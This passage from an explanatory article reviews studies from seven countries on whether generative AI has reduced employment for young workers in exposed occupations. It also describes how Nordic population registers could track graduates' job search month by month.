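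The results differ for a narrower age group. Hernæs and Kostøl applied the method Brynjolfsson and colleagues had used to find the 19% shortfall in the United States, and saw no gap among full-time Norwegian workers aged 22 to 25 until early 2025. The gap then grew quickly, and by February 2026 employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations was about 30% lower relative to the least exposed fifth. The average gap since ChatGPT's release was only about 3%, because the gap opened only recently. The Danish data stop just before the Norwegian gap opened. However, the drop covers less than a year, and employment in the two groups of occupations had not moved together before ChatGPT's release either.

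Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise results for Sweden, Finland and the United Kingdom, where the economist Klein Teeselink used Revelio's résumé data. Gizmodo reports on an Irish government study. The Banque de France published its findings in October 2026, and Statistics Canada published its own in November.

| Country | What the study counts | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Headcount | Ages 22–25 | 5.5% lower by early 2025 in the most exposed quarter of occupations |
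| Finland | Headcount | Young workers | No gap between more and less exposed occupations |
| Norway | Unemployment | All ages | Rose more in exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Headcount | Junior and senior staff | 0.3% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, mainly in junior and well-paid jobs |
| Ireland | Headcount by sector | Ages 15–29 | Down 1% in high-risk sectors and more than 20% in technology between 2023 and 2025 |
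| France | Permanent hires and headcount | Young people | Hires fell more in exposed occupations, with no clear fall in headcount |
| Canada | Hires | Young people | Fell in jobs with little exposure too, with no broad sign of a large AI effect |

Four of the seven results use only headcount, and none is a job-finding rate. The French result shows the problem with relying on headcount, which can hold steady while graduates compete for fewer openings if fewer people leave their jobs. Employers may also have replaced permanent jobs with temporary ones, which would leave headcount unchanged.

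The Irish figures for technology resemble the American ones, since employment in the sector grew by 12% among people aged 30 to 59 and shrank among younger people. But a sector count includes receptionists, sales staff and programmers, and technology firms in many countries hired heavily during the pandemic. The Canadian result fits a general slump in hiring better than one caused by AI. The British estimate is very small, but it averages over all staff and would be larger for junior workers alone.

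Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland have similar labour markets but different results, so institutions do not explain the differences well. Central banks raised interest rates in all these countries at about the time generative AI arrived, and Hernæs and Kostøl note that the Swedish study attributes part of the decline to the higher rates. They also cite Klein Teeselink and Carey's study of 39 countries, which finds that exposure to AI reduced job advertisements more where the law makes dismissal harder. If so, AI would lengthen job search most in the countries where the fewest people lose their jobs to it.

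### Following a graduate through population registers

Researchers could measure graduates' job search far better in the Nordic countries than these studies do. Denmark gives every resident a personal number, and its tax authority has monthly records of the pay, hours, occupation and industry of every job since 2008. Norwegian employers file similar monthly reports that include each job's start date. Statistical offices in both countries also hold education and benefit records that researchers can link to the same people.

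A researcher could therefore track everyone who finished a degree in June 2026 and see, month by month, who registered as unemployed, started another course, moved abroad, or found work, and in which occupation they found it. No US source combines all of this. The Current Population Survey follows an address for only four months at a time, payroll records leave out people without a job, and US records linking university transcripts to earnings do not show occupations.

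Registers would also solve much of the problem of assigning exposure to people who have never worked in their field. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café would keep the exposure score of her degree, and the register would show whether she later became a programmer. Suppose that 70% of accounting graduates had a job in their field within six months in 2019 and 60% in 2026, while the share for nurses stayed at 85%. Because a register follows the same people over time, researchers could see how much of the fall for accountants came from graduates being unemployed, returning to university or working in shops, without having to compare separate samples.

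Registers do not record job applications, so a student who began applying in January would appear to start her search only when she graduated. Graduates who look for work without registering as unemployed would appear only as people without earnings. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom would still complicate any comparison between graduating classes. Neither Humlum and Vestergaard nor Hernæs and Kostøl have yet used the registers in this way.
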